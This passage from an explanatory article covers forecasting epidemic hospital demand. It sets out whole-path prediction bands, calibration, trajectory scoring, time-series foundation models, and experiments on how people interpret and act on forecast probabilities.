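*Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. If a forecast covers two or more periods and gives a continuous distribution for each, at least two joint distributions match every single-period forecast exactly but give different probabilities for events that depend on the whole path.

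A two-week example shows the idea of the proof. It uses a random number U, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. In the first case, demand is at percentile U of its forecast in both weeks. In the second, it is at U in the first week and 1 − U in the second. Each week's forecast is correct in both cases, because 1 − U has the same distribution as U. If the hospital has enough beds to meet the 90th percentile of demand each week, the chance that it runs short in at least one week is 10% in the first case, when U is above 0.9, and 20% in the second, when U is above 0.9 or below 0.1.

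More accurate weekly forecasts therefore can't solve the problem. The range around the average total number of patients depends on the missing information, as do the peak, the first day of a shortage and its length. Some whole-period figures don't depend on it, such as the average total itself, which is the sum of the weekly averages.

A planner who has only weekly forecasts has to assume how the weeks are related. In an epidemic, high weeks tend to follow high weeks, so the easiest assumption, that the weeks are independent, is usually wrong. Perez-Diaz and colleagues point out that assuming independence makes long runs of high values look too rare. It can also make a shortage at some point look too likely. If the first row of the table is correct, a planner who assumes independence will put the chance of any shortage at 19% instead of 10%, and the chance of a two-week shortage at 1% instead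 of 10%.

### Building a whole-path band

A whole-path band has to contain the entire future course of demand with a stated probability. Joining the weekly intervals does not achieve this. If 26 weekly 95% intervals are independent, the probability that they all hold is 0.95²⁶, or about 26%. Demand in different weeks is rarely independent, and *Bootstrap Joint Prediction Regions* (Wolf and Wunderli, 2015) gives limits on this probability for any kind of dependence. For 26 weeks the limits are 0% and 95%, too wide a range to be useful.

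Jordà, Knüppel and Marcellino (2012), in *Empirical Simultaneous Prediction Regions for Path-Forecasts*, simulated series in which each value depended partly on the one before. Twelve consecutive 95% intervals all contained the actual values 60% of the time when this dependence was moderate and 74% of the time when it was strong. If the intervals were independent, this would happen 54% of the time.

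Modellers who have trajectories can build a proper whole-path band in four steps, which Perez-Diaz and colleagues set out:

1. For each week, find the centre of the simulated values (such as the median) and a measure of their spread (such as the standard deviation).
2. For each trajectory, divide its distance from the centre in each week by that week's spread. Keep only the largest result, d.
3. For a 90% band, find the number c such that 90% of trajectories have a d of c or less.
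4. In each week, draw the band from c spreads below the centre to c spreads above it.

A trajectory stays inside this band every week exactly when its d is at most c, so the band contains 90% of the trajectories from start to finish.

Suppose the centres for three weeks are 50, 80 and 60 patients, and the spreads are 5, 20 and 10. A trajectory with 55, 110 and 70 patients is 1, 1.5 and 1 spreads from the centres, so its d, the largest of these distances, is 1.5. If 90% of trajectories have a d of 2 or less, the band runs from 40 to 60 patients in the first week, 40 to 120 in the second and 40 to 80 in the third. A pointwise 90% band based on bell curves would run from about 47 to 113 in the second week.

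A band that extends the same distance above and below the centre fits many epidemics poorly, because a few simulations go very high and none can go below zero. Modellers can instead calculate the band on a logarithmic scale, or measure the spread separately above and below the centre. If only high demand matters, they can ignore distances below the centre and publish only an upper limit.

A hospital that must choose one number of beds for the whole winter still needs a percentile of the simulated peaks. The band is more useful for preparations that can change from week to week, such as staff rotas. Perez-Diaz and colleagues give the example of a dam manager who schedules a week of water releases.

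### Where the method came from

Economists worked on this problem before epidemiologists did, because central banks publish inflation forecasts several years ahead. Jordà and Marcellino (2007), in *Path Forecast Evaluation*, observed that economists built fan charts from the percentiles for each period separately, although many questions about a forecast concern the whole path. They built bands for the whole path using a method the statistician Henry Scheffé published in 1953, and their formulas assumed that forecast errors follow a bell curve.

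Wolf and Wunderli objected to that assumption because more data won't make the distribution of a forecast error bell-shaped. The average of many observations tends towards a bell curve, but a forecast error concerns a single future value. They used a bootstrap instead. The computer generates many artificial histories resembling the real one, makes a forecast from each and records the errors. The largest scaled error in each artificial history is then used as d in the steps above.

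An older, simpler method widens each weekly interval. For a 95% band over 26 weeks, each interval gets a 0.2% chance of missing instead of 5%, so the chances add up to no more than 5%. If each week's forecast follows a bell curve, this makes the intervals about 58% wider. The resulting band is safe but generally wider than necessary, because it allows for the least favourable relation between the weeks. If all the weeks moved exactly together, the intervals would need no widening. The method that uses the largest distance in each trajectory calculates the necessary widening from the simulations.

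### Calibrating the band on past errors

A 90% band made from trajectories contains 90% of the simulated futures, but it will contain the real future 90% of the time only if the model is right.

Perez-Diaz and colleagues therefore recommend calibrating the band on past forecasts that were not used to fit the model. Modellers find each forecast's largest scaled error over the whole forecast period, then use these errors, instead of the trajectories, to choose c. This is a form of conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set the width of an interval. Like IHME's intervals from April 2020, the band is reliable only if future errors resemble past ones.

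It also needs many past forecasts, because each forecast period supplies only one largest error. If next winter is like the previous ones, its largest error is equally likely to fall anywhere in a ranking of every winter's largest error. With 19 past winters, it has a one-in-20 chance of ranking first, so a 95% band needs at least 19 past winters. A 90% band needs at least nine. Few diseases have that many comparable seasons of forecasts. Modellers could add forecasts for other regions, but neighbouring regions tend to have surges at the same time, so ten regions in one winter provide much less information than ten winters.

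The formal guarantee also requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Time series often break this requirement, as the summary of *JANET*, a conformal method for whole paths, notes. A new variant also breaks it, because the errors from five quiet winters are a poor guide to those in the first winter of a virus that spreads twice as fast.

Jordà and colleagues tried a related correction on the economic forecasts of the US Federal Reserve's staff, who do not publish their model. They used the errors of 40 earlier forecasts to set the bands for each of 75 later ones, which covered five quarters each. Their own bands allowed for the correlation between quarters:

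| | Whole path inside, inflation | Whole path inside, growth |
|---|---|---|
| Separate 68% intervals | 31% | 27% |
| Jordà and colleagues' 68% bands | 60% | 51% |
| Separate 95% intervals | 88% | 73% |
| Jordà and colleagues' 95% bands | 93% | 91% |

The new bands' coverage fell below their stated probabilities partly by design, because Jordà and colleagues wanted to detect unusual trajectories and would tolerate a single stray quarter. The 95% figures probably also benefited from luck, because the test began in 1985, as the American economy was becoming calmer, and the first bands were based on the larger errors of a more turbulent decade. The Bank of England was in the opposite position in 2021, with a shock about to follow calm years.

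*The Simulacrum* (2026) proposes training a neural network to produce whole-path bands directly. The network learns from many simulated series, and training rewards bands that contain the entire path at the right rate, averaged across those series. The bands could therefore be reliable on average but too narrow for one kind of series, such as a fast-growing epidemic.

Perez-Diaz and colleagues stress that conformal methods control how often the outcome falls inside the band, which is different from giving a reliable probability for a particular event. To estimate a hospital's chance of running short, modellers need trajectories, not just a calibrated band, and they need to check the resulting probabilities against what happened.

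### Width and duration

Whole-path bands are wide, and they can look alarming for much longer than any surge would last. Each of the ten simulated epidemics described earlier has 100 patients in a different week and 50 in the weeks on either side. If modellers use the average as the centre and the standard deviation as the spread, the top of the 90% band is between 100 and 108 patients in all ten weeks, although each epidemic is at 100 for only one week. As with a curve box plot, planners therefore need a separate count of how long demand stays high.

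Wolf and Wunderli propose narrowing the band by allowing outcomes to fall outside it in a few periods. In a 24-month inflation forecast, for example, an economist might accept up to two misses. Modellers can then build the band from each trajectory's third-largest distance instead of its largest.

Letting an outcome leave the band for part of the forecast period may be reasonable for inflation, but it could be disastrous for a hospital. If each of the ten epidemics may leave the band for one week, the top of the 90% band falls to between 50 and 56 patients. Every epidemic then satisfies the rule, but the week outside the band is always the peak.

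### Scoring whole trajectories

Forecasters can't tell whether their trajectories are realistic by scoring each week separately. Suppose demand in each of two weeks will be either 0 or 100 patients, with equal chances. One forecaster expects both weeks to be the same, so the trajectories are (0, 0) and (100, 100). Another expects them to be opposite, so the trajectories are (0, 100) and (100, 0). Both forecasters give the same forecast for each week, so they will get the same weighted interval score, or any other week-by-week score, whatever happens.

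The energy score can tell them apart, because it treats each trajectory as a single point in a space with one dimension for each week. For M trajectories x₁ to x_M and an actual course y, it is

energy score = average distance from each x to y − ½ × average distance between pairs of x's

The second average covers all M² pairs, including each trajectory paired with itself. It avoids penalising forecasters merely for giving a range. Lower scores are better. If demand is 100 in both weeks, the first forecaster scores 35 and the second 65.

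The energy score is still a poor guide to how well a forecast predicts peaks. Suppose an epidemic brings 0, 100 and 0 patients in three successive weeks. A forecast with a single trajectory of 0, 0 and 100, which has the right peak a week late, gets an energy score of 141. A forecast of no patients at all gets 100, and lower scores are better. A hospital would much rather have had the late forecast. Adding trajectories with different peak dates reduces this problem, but the score still combines height, timing and every ordinary week in one number.

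Forecasters can instead score the quantity that matters to the planner. For the height of the peak, they can compare the forecast distribution of peaks with the actual one. For the chance of a shortage, they can use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if a shortage happened, 0 if it didn't).

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PathFM*, measured how much forecasting models improved on a simple baseline that repeats the previous season, across 94 tasks. Besides the energy score, they scored the total, the maximum, the first time that a series passed a threshold, and two measures of how values change over time. Google's TimesFM-3 did better than the larger version of PathFM, their own model, on the energy score (a 51% improvement against 50%) but worse on the maximum (49% against 52%). An older model, Toto 1.0, was 26% better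 than the baseline on the energy score but 14% worse on the maximum.

They also ran an experiment to separate the effect of the weekly forecasts from that of the connections between them. For each forecast, they took 128 trajectories from PathFM and shuffled the simulated values among the trajectories, keeping each value at its original time. This left any score computed one time step at a time unchanged, but the average improvement over the baseline on the six whole-path scores fell from 55% to 47%.

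### General-purpose forecasting models

PathFM and TimesFM-3 are time-series foundation models. Developers train these models on huge collections of series from many fields, such as electricity use, traffic and web visits, so that people can apply them to new series without further training. A hospital with no modelling team could use one to forecast admissions.

Whether it could also learn its risk of a shortage depends on what the model produces. Perez-Diaz and colleagues surveyed models published between 2017 and October 2025 and sorted them by the most detailed forecast each one offered:

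| Most detailed forecast | Number of models |
|---|---|
| A single value for each time step | 28 |
| A distribution of an assumed shape for each step | 7 |
| Quantiles for each step | 7 |
| Whole trajectories | 11 |

The first two groups make up two-thirds of the 53 models. Adding the models that give quantiles brings the share that did not provide trajectories to four in five. The survey may slightly undercount trajectory models. It puts DeepAR and Toto in the second group, but Yao and colleagues note that both can produce trajectories by simulating one part of the future and then using it to simulate the next. Counting these two would raise the number of trajectory models to 13.

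Some developers have since switched from trajectories to quantiles. The first version of Amazon's Chronos produced trajectories, but its successors, Chronos-Bolt and Chronos-2, give quantiles. Its developers reported better accuracy and much faster forecasts. The second version of Toto also switched to quantiles. In October 2026, Yao and colleagues found that most of the leading models still gave only quantiles for each step, which they attribute partly to the standard benchmarks. Getting the connections between steps right doesn't improve a model's rank when the ranking is based on single-step scores.

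Speed is becoming a weaker reason to leave trajectories out, and the extra time they take is irrelevant to a hospital that forecasts once a week. On one graphics processor, the smaller version of PathFM produced 32 trajectories in about 52 milliseconds, while Chronos-2 produced its quantiles in 22 milliseconds.

Planners can also rebuild trajectories from quantiles if they have a long record of the series. The method that worked best in Yao and colleagues' tests uses the record to estimate how strongly each value depends on the previous one, then connects the quantiles accordingly. TimesFM-3 with this method matched PathFM almost exactly on the combined whole-path score, and the small difference could have been chance. But when both models were given only the last 64 values of each series, PathFM was clearly ahead, improving on the baseline by 43% compared with 40% for TimesFM-3. Rebuilding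 trajectories is therefore least reliable for a new disease, which has a short record, even though that is when planners most need them.

These results deserve some caution because the researchers, most of whom work at Amazon, designed both the model and the benchmark. The tasks also come from many fields, so a high average score does not show that a model can predict an epidemic wave. Producing trajectories also does not make a model well calibrated. PathFM's 90% intervals did much better than most of the pandemic forecasts but still contained too few outcomes (86.5%).

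### Why squared error smooths out extremes

Developers often train forecasting models that give a single value, including AI weather models, to minimise average squared error. The forecast that does this is the average of all the possible futures, so if several different storms are possible, the forecast may not look like a storm.

Suppose a storm is equally likely to drop 100 millimetres of rain on either of two towns and will leave the other dry. A model that predicts 50 millimetres for both is always wrong by 50, so its squared error is 2,500 for each town. A model that predicts 100 millimetres for one town and none for the other is exactly right half the time and wrong by 100 in each town the other half, so its average squared error is 5,000. Training to minimise squared error therefore favours the first model, although it never predicts heavy rain and the two towns can't both get 50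 millimetres.

Perez-Diaz and colleagues explain that the same thing happens over time. Averaging possible futures removes the rapid ups and downs that differ from one future to the next and keeps the slow changes that all the futures share. Training on absolute error gives the median at each step instead of the average, with much the same effect.

The smoothing gets worse further ahead. The possible storms in a forecast for tomorrow are all in nearly the same place, so their average still looks like a storm, but in a forecast for next week they are so scattered that averaging them gives light rain over a whole region.

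A generative model avoids this by learning to produce one plausible future at a time. In the two-town example, half of its forecasts would put 100 millimetres on the first town, and the other half would put it on the second. Google DeepMind's GenCast forecasts the weather this way. PathFM does the same for time series. It starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a complete trajectory, so different noise gives a different future.

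Yao and colleagues tested how well this preserves variability in 135 chaotic systems, where, as in the atmosphere, tiny initial differences grow until the outcomes have little in common. One was the Lorenz system, three equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz derived from a simplified model of rising and sinking air. The researchers measured each model's percentage error over 512 steps. They then ran the models for 4,096 steps and compared the distribution of values each model produced with that of the real system, using the Wasserstein distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

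| Model | How it continues a long forecast | Error over 512 steps | Distance from the real distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | From its central forecast | 40.1 | 9.69 |
| PANDA | From its central forecast | 41.2 | 0.59 |
| Chronos-1 | From random samples | 47.2 | 0.41 |
| PathFM | From random samples | 34.5 | 0.25 |

A separate stretch of the real systems had a distance of 0.05. In the Lorenz system, the models that continued from a central forecast lost most of their variation within 256 steps, while PathFM's forecasts kept swinging between the system's two regions, as the real system does. Chronos-2's distance from the truth, 9.69, is probably too large to be explained by flattening alone, so some of its forecasts may have drifted well outside the real range.

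The newer of the two Chronos versions had the smaller error over 512 steps but was much worse at reproducing the range of values. A developer who looked only at the error would have chosen the version less useful for judging extremes.

PathFM corrected only part of the problem. It reduced this distance and three other measures of long-run behaviour by 49% to 69% compared with PANDA, a model built specifically for chaotic systems, but all four were still four to six times as large as for the real systems. The atmosphere is far more complicated than these equations, and the tests did not measure how often the most extreme values occurred. The results support using generative models to keep extremes in a forecast, but forecasters would still have to check the probabilities of record winds or rainfall against real events.

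Epidemic modellers can also limit the flattening by building the mechanics of infection into the model. In *How (Not) to Hybridize Neural and Mechanistic Models for Epidemiological Forecasting*, Su, Lee and colleagues (2026) train a neural network on squared error, but the network only estimates how fast people catch the disease, recover and lose immunity. Standard epidemic equations then produce the forecast, so the curve has to rise and fall as an epidemic does. Across five datasets, this method reduced the typical error by 21% to 63% compared with the best alternative and predicted peaks most accurately. But the equations produce a single curve, so a hospital would still need many runs with different inputs to estimate its chance of running out of beds.

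## How people read and act on forecast ranges

Hospital managers can have a well-calibrated forecast of their chance of running out of beds and still decide badly. They must understand the forecast, trust it and act on it, and doing one doesn't guarantee the next. Research reviewed in *Impact of COVID-19 forecast visualizations on pandemic risk perceptions* (Padilla, Hosseinpour and colleagues, 2022) found that people read COVID-19 charts more accurately, and worried more, when the vertical axis was linear instead of logarithmic. But *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support* (Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues, 2020) found that the choice of axis did not affect support for confinement.

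### How people misread bands and tracks

Many readers treat the central line as the forecast and ignore the band around it. For *Visual preferences for communicating modelling*, Hadley, Rich and colleagues (2025) interviewed 27 modellers, advisers and policymakers from 13 countries. They heard that many modelling teams stopped showing a central line during the pandemic because officials concentrated on its exact values. One interviewee said, "We refused to show anyone a median!"

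During the Delta wave, South Korean modellers showed the government several estimates at once, and officials could not tell whether cases were going up or down. For the Omicron wave, the modellers used a single best estimate instead. A single estimate is a reasonable way to show whether cases are rising or falling, but it would be a poor guide to how many beds to provide.

People tend to treat the edge of a band as a sharp boundary between what can and can't happen, as some officials in Grand Forks did when they took 49 feet as a maximum. But if the top of a band is at 170 beds, a demand for 171 is almost as likely as a demand for 169. Readers can also mistake the edge for a possible course of the epidemic. To prevent this, Moss and colleagues drew several randomly chosen trajectories over their Australian bands, which they found surprisingly useful.

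Many people think the widening hurricane cone shows the storm growing. Padilla and colleagues report that this mistake persists even after people are taught to read the cone correctly. The mistake largely disappears when forecasters replace the cone with individual simulated tracks.

*Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data* compared ensemble displays, which show individual storm tracks, with summary displays by asking people to judge a storm's size and intensity at an oil rig in one of 12 places on the map. When people judge a single place from the tracks, they may give too much weight to one that happens to pass over it. Suppose a map shows 20 tracks chosen at random, and two neighbouring towns each have a 5% chance of a direct hit. Each town has a 36% chance of having no track over it, so one may look safe and the other in danger even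 though their risks are the same.

### Charts that make people more worried

Padilla and colleagues tested COVID-19 forecast charts on 2,549 people in California and New York in October and December 2020. Each person answered 12 questions about the virus's risk on a seven-point scale, looked at one chart of deaths for at least 90 seconds, and then answered the questions again.

In December, a chart with six separate model forecasts raised Californians' average rating by 0.41 points. The other charts, including ones with 50% and 95% intervals and one with no forecast, raised it by 0.19 to 0.26. In October, a chart with all 35 available models raised the rating by only 0.14 points, hardly more than the 0.13 for a chart with no forecast. A chart with a 50% interval left it almost unchanged.

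These results don't show that separate forecasts help people understand the risk, because the questions had no correct answers and the researchers did not measure what people did afterwards. The separate forecasts also came from six models a specialist had picked, while the intervals summarised all 35, so some of the difference may have come from which forecasts people saw.

The direction of the line also affected how worried people became. In October, Californians who saw total deaths, which can only rise or stay level, became more worried. Those who saw weekly deaths, which were falling, on average did not. A health department could therefore raise or lower public concern by choosing which of the two to plot, without changing the forecast.

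### Whether ranges reduce trust

Officials often fear that admitting uncertainty will reduce public trust in them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments that tested this with 5,780 people. Participants read short news-style texts about subjects such as unemployment, migration or the number of tigers in India. Some saw only an estimate, while others also saw a numerical range or a sentence warning that the true figure could be higher or lower.

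The table combines the four online experiments. It gives the effects in standard deviations, compared with the estimate alone. An effect of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large.

| | Numerical range | Verbal warning |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | 0.43 higher | 0.88 higher |
| Trust in the number | 0.15 lower | 0.55 lower |
| Trust in the source | 0.03 lower | 0.21 lower |

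In the fifth experiment, 1,531 people read a real article on the BBC News website. Some saw that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, and others saw the same figure with a range from 3.7% to 4.1%. The range made the figure seem slightly less certain but had no measurable effect on trust in the number or in the statisticians.

When van der Bles and colleagues doubled the width of a range, people did not see the number as significantly more uncertain or trust it significantly less, probably because they had no way of knowing what a normal width was. In another experiment, even a range of 17,000 to 215,000 around a reported fall in unemployment of 116,000 did not significantly reduce trust. Writing the same uncertainty as "±99,000" did, so the notation may matter more than the width.

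The numbers in these experiments all described the present or the past, and participants never found out whether an estimate was wrong. People who use forecasts find out within days or weeks, and their trust then depends on what happened. The experiments are good evidence that publishing a range does little harm at first, but they don't show how people react after a surge has gone above it.

### Whether people make better decisions

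Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) state their main findings in their title, *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*. LeClerc (2014) describes similar experiments in detail in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*. In the first, 304 students played the manager of a road maintenance company for 120 simulated winter nights. Each night they could spend $1,000 on salt or risk a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. Salting was worthwhile under the cost-loss rule when the chance of freezing was above one in six, or about 17%.

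All the students saw a forecast temperature. Some also saw the chance of freezing, either as a percentage or as a number of days out of 100, and others saw advice on whether to salt, based on the 17% threshold. LeClerc then made the forecasts less accurate for half of the nights. The table covers the 150 students who had the more accurate forecasts first. It shows how much more their decisions cost per night, on average, than the best possible decisions.

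| Forecast | More accurate forecasts | Less accurate forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $140 | $521 |
| Temperature and advice | $127 | $459 |
| Temperature and percentage | $91 | $355 |
| Temperature and days out of 100 | $89 | $320 |

The probabilities reduced the extra cost by about a third, and students who saw them trusted the forecasts more. But these students still took too many risks. On the nights with less accurate forecasts, the chance of freezing was never below 26%, so the best policy was to salt every night, which cost $1,000. The students' costs averaged $1,355. Even with the more accurate forecasts, their costs averaged about $1,015, so they would have done slightly better by ignoring the forecast and always salting.

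The students had the most difficulty acting on low probabilities. When the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, students who saw percentages failed to salt 65% of the time, compared with 51% for students who saw only the temperature. They were much better at not wasting salt when the chance was between 10% and 16%. Students apparently thought 20% was too low to bother with. Of the 155 students who were given probabilities, only two described comparing the cost of salt with the penalty.

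The payment rules probably encouraged some of this gambling. Students earned cash only if they finished with more money than they would have had by salting every night, so the safest policy earned nothing, and a student who had already lost too much had little reason to be careful. A real manager might be more cautious. But all the groups had the same rules, so the rules don't explain why probabilities helped.

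Dismissing low probabilities is a serious problem for a hospital, because its threshold for action may be a 10% chance of a shortage or less. A manager who sees a 15% chance could easily decide that the shortage probably won't happen and do nothing.

Advice alone did not solve this. In a second experiment, with 169 students, LeClerc explained either how the advice was calculated or why following it would pay in the long run. Neither explanation significantly improved decisions or trust. In a third, with 178 students, those given both the advice and a probability made decisions that cost $1,034 to $1,054 a night, compared with $1,121 for those given only the temperature. They still failed to salt more than half the time when the risk was just above the threshold, about as often as the other students. People seem to want the probability so they can judge for themselves, but many then decide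 that a one-in-five risk is worth taking.

The students were at university and mostly about 19 years old. Joslyn (2021) summarises the wider research in *Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions* and concludes that people do not need higher education or special abilities to benefit from numerical probabilities. This makes it more likely that planners, who are used to working with numbers, would benefit too.

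### Whether wide ranges stop people from acting

Some officials say wide ranges are useless to them. Decision-makers in Hong Kong and mainland China told Hadley and colleagues that wide intervals confused them, and they often asked modellers for estimates they could act on. Advisers in New Zealand called the worst examples "crayon diagrams" because the uncertainty was so large that someone could have drawn them with a crayon.

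This complaint about the charts is fair, but it doesn't justify narrowing the range. In the hospital example at the beginning, simulated peaks ran from 100 to 200 beds, and the manager could still work out that 190 was the right number. The officials in Hong Kong and mainland China also wanted modellers to explain what the estimates meant for policy, which they can do without pretending to know more than they do.

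The road-salting experiment also counts against the idea that uncertainty causes paralysis. LeClerc looked at nights when salting was the right decision with both the accurate and the less accurate forecasts. With the less accurate forecasts, students who saw probabilities salted more often (72% of the time, up from 64%), while students who didn't see them salted less often (58%, down from 63%). If the forecast is a little above freezing, greater uncertainty means a greater chance of frost, and only students who saw the probability had a clear reason to respond to it.

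*Uncertain About Uncertainty*, a set of experiments from 2021, produced a similar result. People decided whether to issue blankets, using charts in which each dot represented an equal share of the probability. They became more cautious when told the forecasters had little confidence in the prediction. Without any statement about confidence, they took more risk than was best. But some people ignored the information and either always or never issued blankets.

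Forecasting severe outcomes can damage a forecaster's credibility, at least at first. In Canada, policymakers found it hard to accept curves that rose so fast they went off the top of the chart, and commentators told Hadley and colleagues that this undermined the modelling. Confidence grew later, as officials compared the models with new data.

*Visualizing epidemiological models for policy*, by Hadley, Holliman and colleagues (2026), argues that an average course with a band around it may be less useful than a chart that draws attention to unlikely but very damaging outcomes. Such a chart could help a hospital, provided it also shows how unlikely those outcomes are. Otherwise, readers could mistake a worst case for a prediction, as many people did in 2009 with a figure of 65,000 swine flu deaths.

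### False alarms

If a hospital postpones surgery whenever the chance of a shortage is 15%, about 85% of those decisions will look like false alarms. People might then start to ignore the warnings.

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) examines this problem. LeClerc's dissertation describes an experiment in which 388 students played the salting game with a penalty of $5,000, so salting was now worthwhile above a 20% chance of freezing. Everyone except a control group received advice on whether to salt, and LeClerc varied the chance of freezing at which the advice was to salt. Half of those who received advice also saw the chance of freezing.

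| Advice to salt from | False alarms | Nightly cost of always following the advice | Actual cost, advice only | Actual cost, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | $963 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 64% | $920 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 60% | $963 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 53% | $1,138 | $1,042 | $997 |

Students did worst when false alarms were most frequent, and trust rose somewhat as false alarms became rarer, but the differences were modest. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% changed the cost very little, and raising it to 40% made people less likely to follow the advice. Adding the probability saved about $50 a night on average, more than raising the threshold above 20% did. A forecaster worried about false alarms should therefore publish the probability before deciding to warn less often.

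The experiment did not test a system with very few false alarms, because even the strictest advice was wrong more than half the time. It also can't reproduce the disruption of leaving home for a hurricane that never arrives. The field studies that LeClerc reviews had mixed results. In some, residents said they stayed partly because of earlier false alarms, but in another, most people who had evacuated unnecessarily were willing to do so again. Some people who stay may feel that a general order doesn't fit their situation.

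A run of bad forecasts may be harder to recover from than a run of unnecessary warnings. In the first salting experiment, students who received the less accurate forecasts first trusted the later, better ones less than other students did, rating them 2.4 out of 5 instead of 2.9. Probabilities also no longer gave them a clear advantage. If planners react the same way, a hospital that relied on the case forecasts of 2020 and 2021 might discount a much better forecast today.

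### What officials and planners say they need

In *Enhancing epidemic forecast usability for policymakers*, Christen, Ombajo and colleagues (2026) surveyed 143 people from 46 countries and interviewed 13. Most of those surveyed had taken part in COVID-19 policy discussions. Asked which measures forecasters had communicated, 64% of the 123 who answered chose the epidemic peak, and slightly more chose the expected effect of interventions.

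The interviewees found forecasts most useful for deciding whether something had crossed a threshold for action. One policymaker described the problem as "more about a binary decision", such as whether to order more tests, than about interpreting detailed estimates. The cost-loss rule covers this kind of decision.

Attitudes to uncertainty varied with country income. In high-income countries, 18 of 25 respondents said that an explicit statement of uncertainty increased their confidence in a forecast, compared with 12 of 35 in lower-middle-income countries and 3 of 13 in low-income countries. Interviewees in poorer countries put more weight on knowing the experts and being able to question them. The groups were small and recruited largely through professional networks, so the exact shares are unreliable, but the difference is large enough to suggest that one standard chart won't suit every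 government.

Both studies of officials relied on what people remembered and said they liked. Preference is a poor substitute for a test of how people use a forecast, since a manager may prefer a simple line and provide too few beds because of it. In Australia, Moss and colleagues had frequent contact with the governments that used their forecasts, but never had the capacity to check formally how readers interpreted their 152 weekly reports.

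The experiments with students and the public test understanding or decisions, but in artificial conditions. A hospital manager has colleagues to consult, knows the costs and may remember earlier winters, all of which should help. But the manager also has to answer to a board for the result, and if the board punishes waste more than shortages, even a manager who understands the forecast perfectly may provide too few beds.

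Officials probably make the same basic misreadings. Padilla and colleagues cite evidence that even published researchers misinterpret confidence intervals, and the officials in the interviews made some of the same mistakes. The size of any improvement in decisions is much less certain. Christen and colleagues suggest studying how people use forecasts during real epidemics or simulation exercises. Researchers could give different groups of hospital managers the same forecast in different formats during an exercise, then compare how many beds each group asked for.

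### Which format suits a hospital with a fixed number of beds

Take the hospital from the beginning again, with simulated peaks spread evenly between 100 and 200 beds, and suppose that it has 170. Its forecasters could describe the risk in several ways:

| Format | What the manager sees | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal label | A shortage is possible | How likely it is |
| 90% range for the peak | 105 to 195 beds | The chance of needing more than 170, which could be anything from 5% to 95% |
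| Exceedance probability | A 30% chance of needing more than 170 beds | When the shortage would come and how long it would last |
| A dozen trajectories, with a line at 170 beds | Perhaps three or four curves crossing the line | An accurate probability |

A verbal label on its own is the worst choice. Van der Bles and colleagues note that people interpret words such as "likely" very differently, and in their experiments the verbal warnings also reduced trust the most. Words can still help alongside a number. A public health official in Iceland told Christen and colleagues that decision-makers often wanted to know whether things would be twice as bad, half as bad or about the same. "A 30% chance of a worse peak than last winter" would answer that kind of question and give the probability.

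The range is better, but the manager has to guess how the probability is distributed inside it, while the exceedance probability gives the risk directly. If postponing surgery is worthwhile when the risk is above 10%, a 30% risk is enough to justify it. Hadley and colleagues found that officials often had to re-explain a forecast to other officials through several layers of government, and a sentence with one number should be easier to pass on accurately than a chart.

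A manager who can still add beds needs several probabilities, such as a 30% chance that demand will exceed 170 beds, a 20% chance that it will exceed 180 and a 10% chance that it will exceed 190. If being one bed short is nine times as bad as having one idle, 190 is the right number. Australian forecasters did something similar when they drew a line on the chart at the intensive-care occupancy of an earlier wave and added a table with the probability of exceeding it. In 2020, they also gave the Victorian government the daily probability that average cases would fall below its targets for easing restrictions.

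Trajectories are a good addition because they show when a shortage might come and how long it might last. New Zealand's modellers chose to show 10 to 15, and told Hadley and colleagues that this conveyed the possible variation better than a single curve. But so few trajectories can't replace the probability of a shortage. If the true chance of a shortage is 10%, there is a 28% chance that none of 12 randomly chosen trajectories will show one, and a manager could conclude that the hospital is safe. Forecasters should calculate the probability from all the simulations and print it beside the chart.

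They should also print the probability at which the hospital has decided to act, because the salting experiments suggest that people who see only the odds will often wait too long. The manager needs to set this threshold before winter, when nobody is yet tempted to dismiss a 15% chance as too small to act on.
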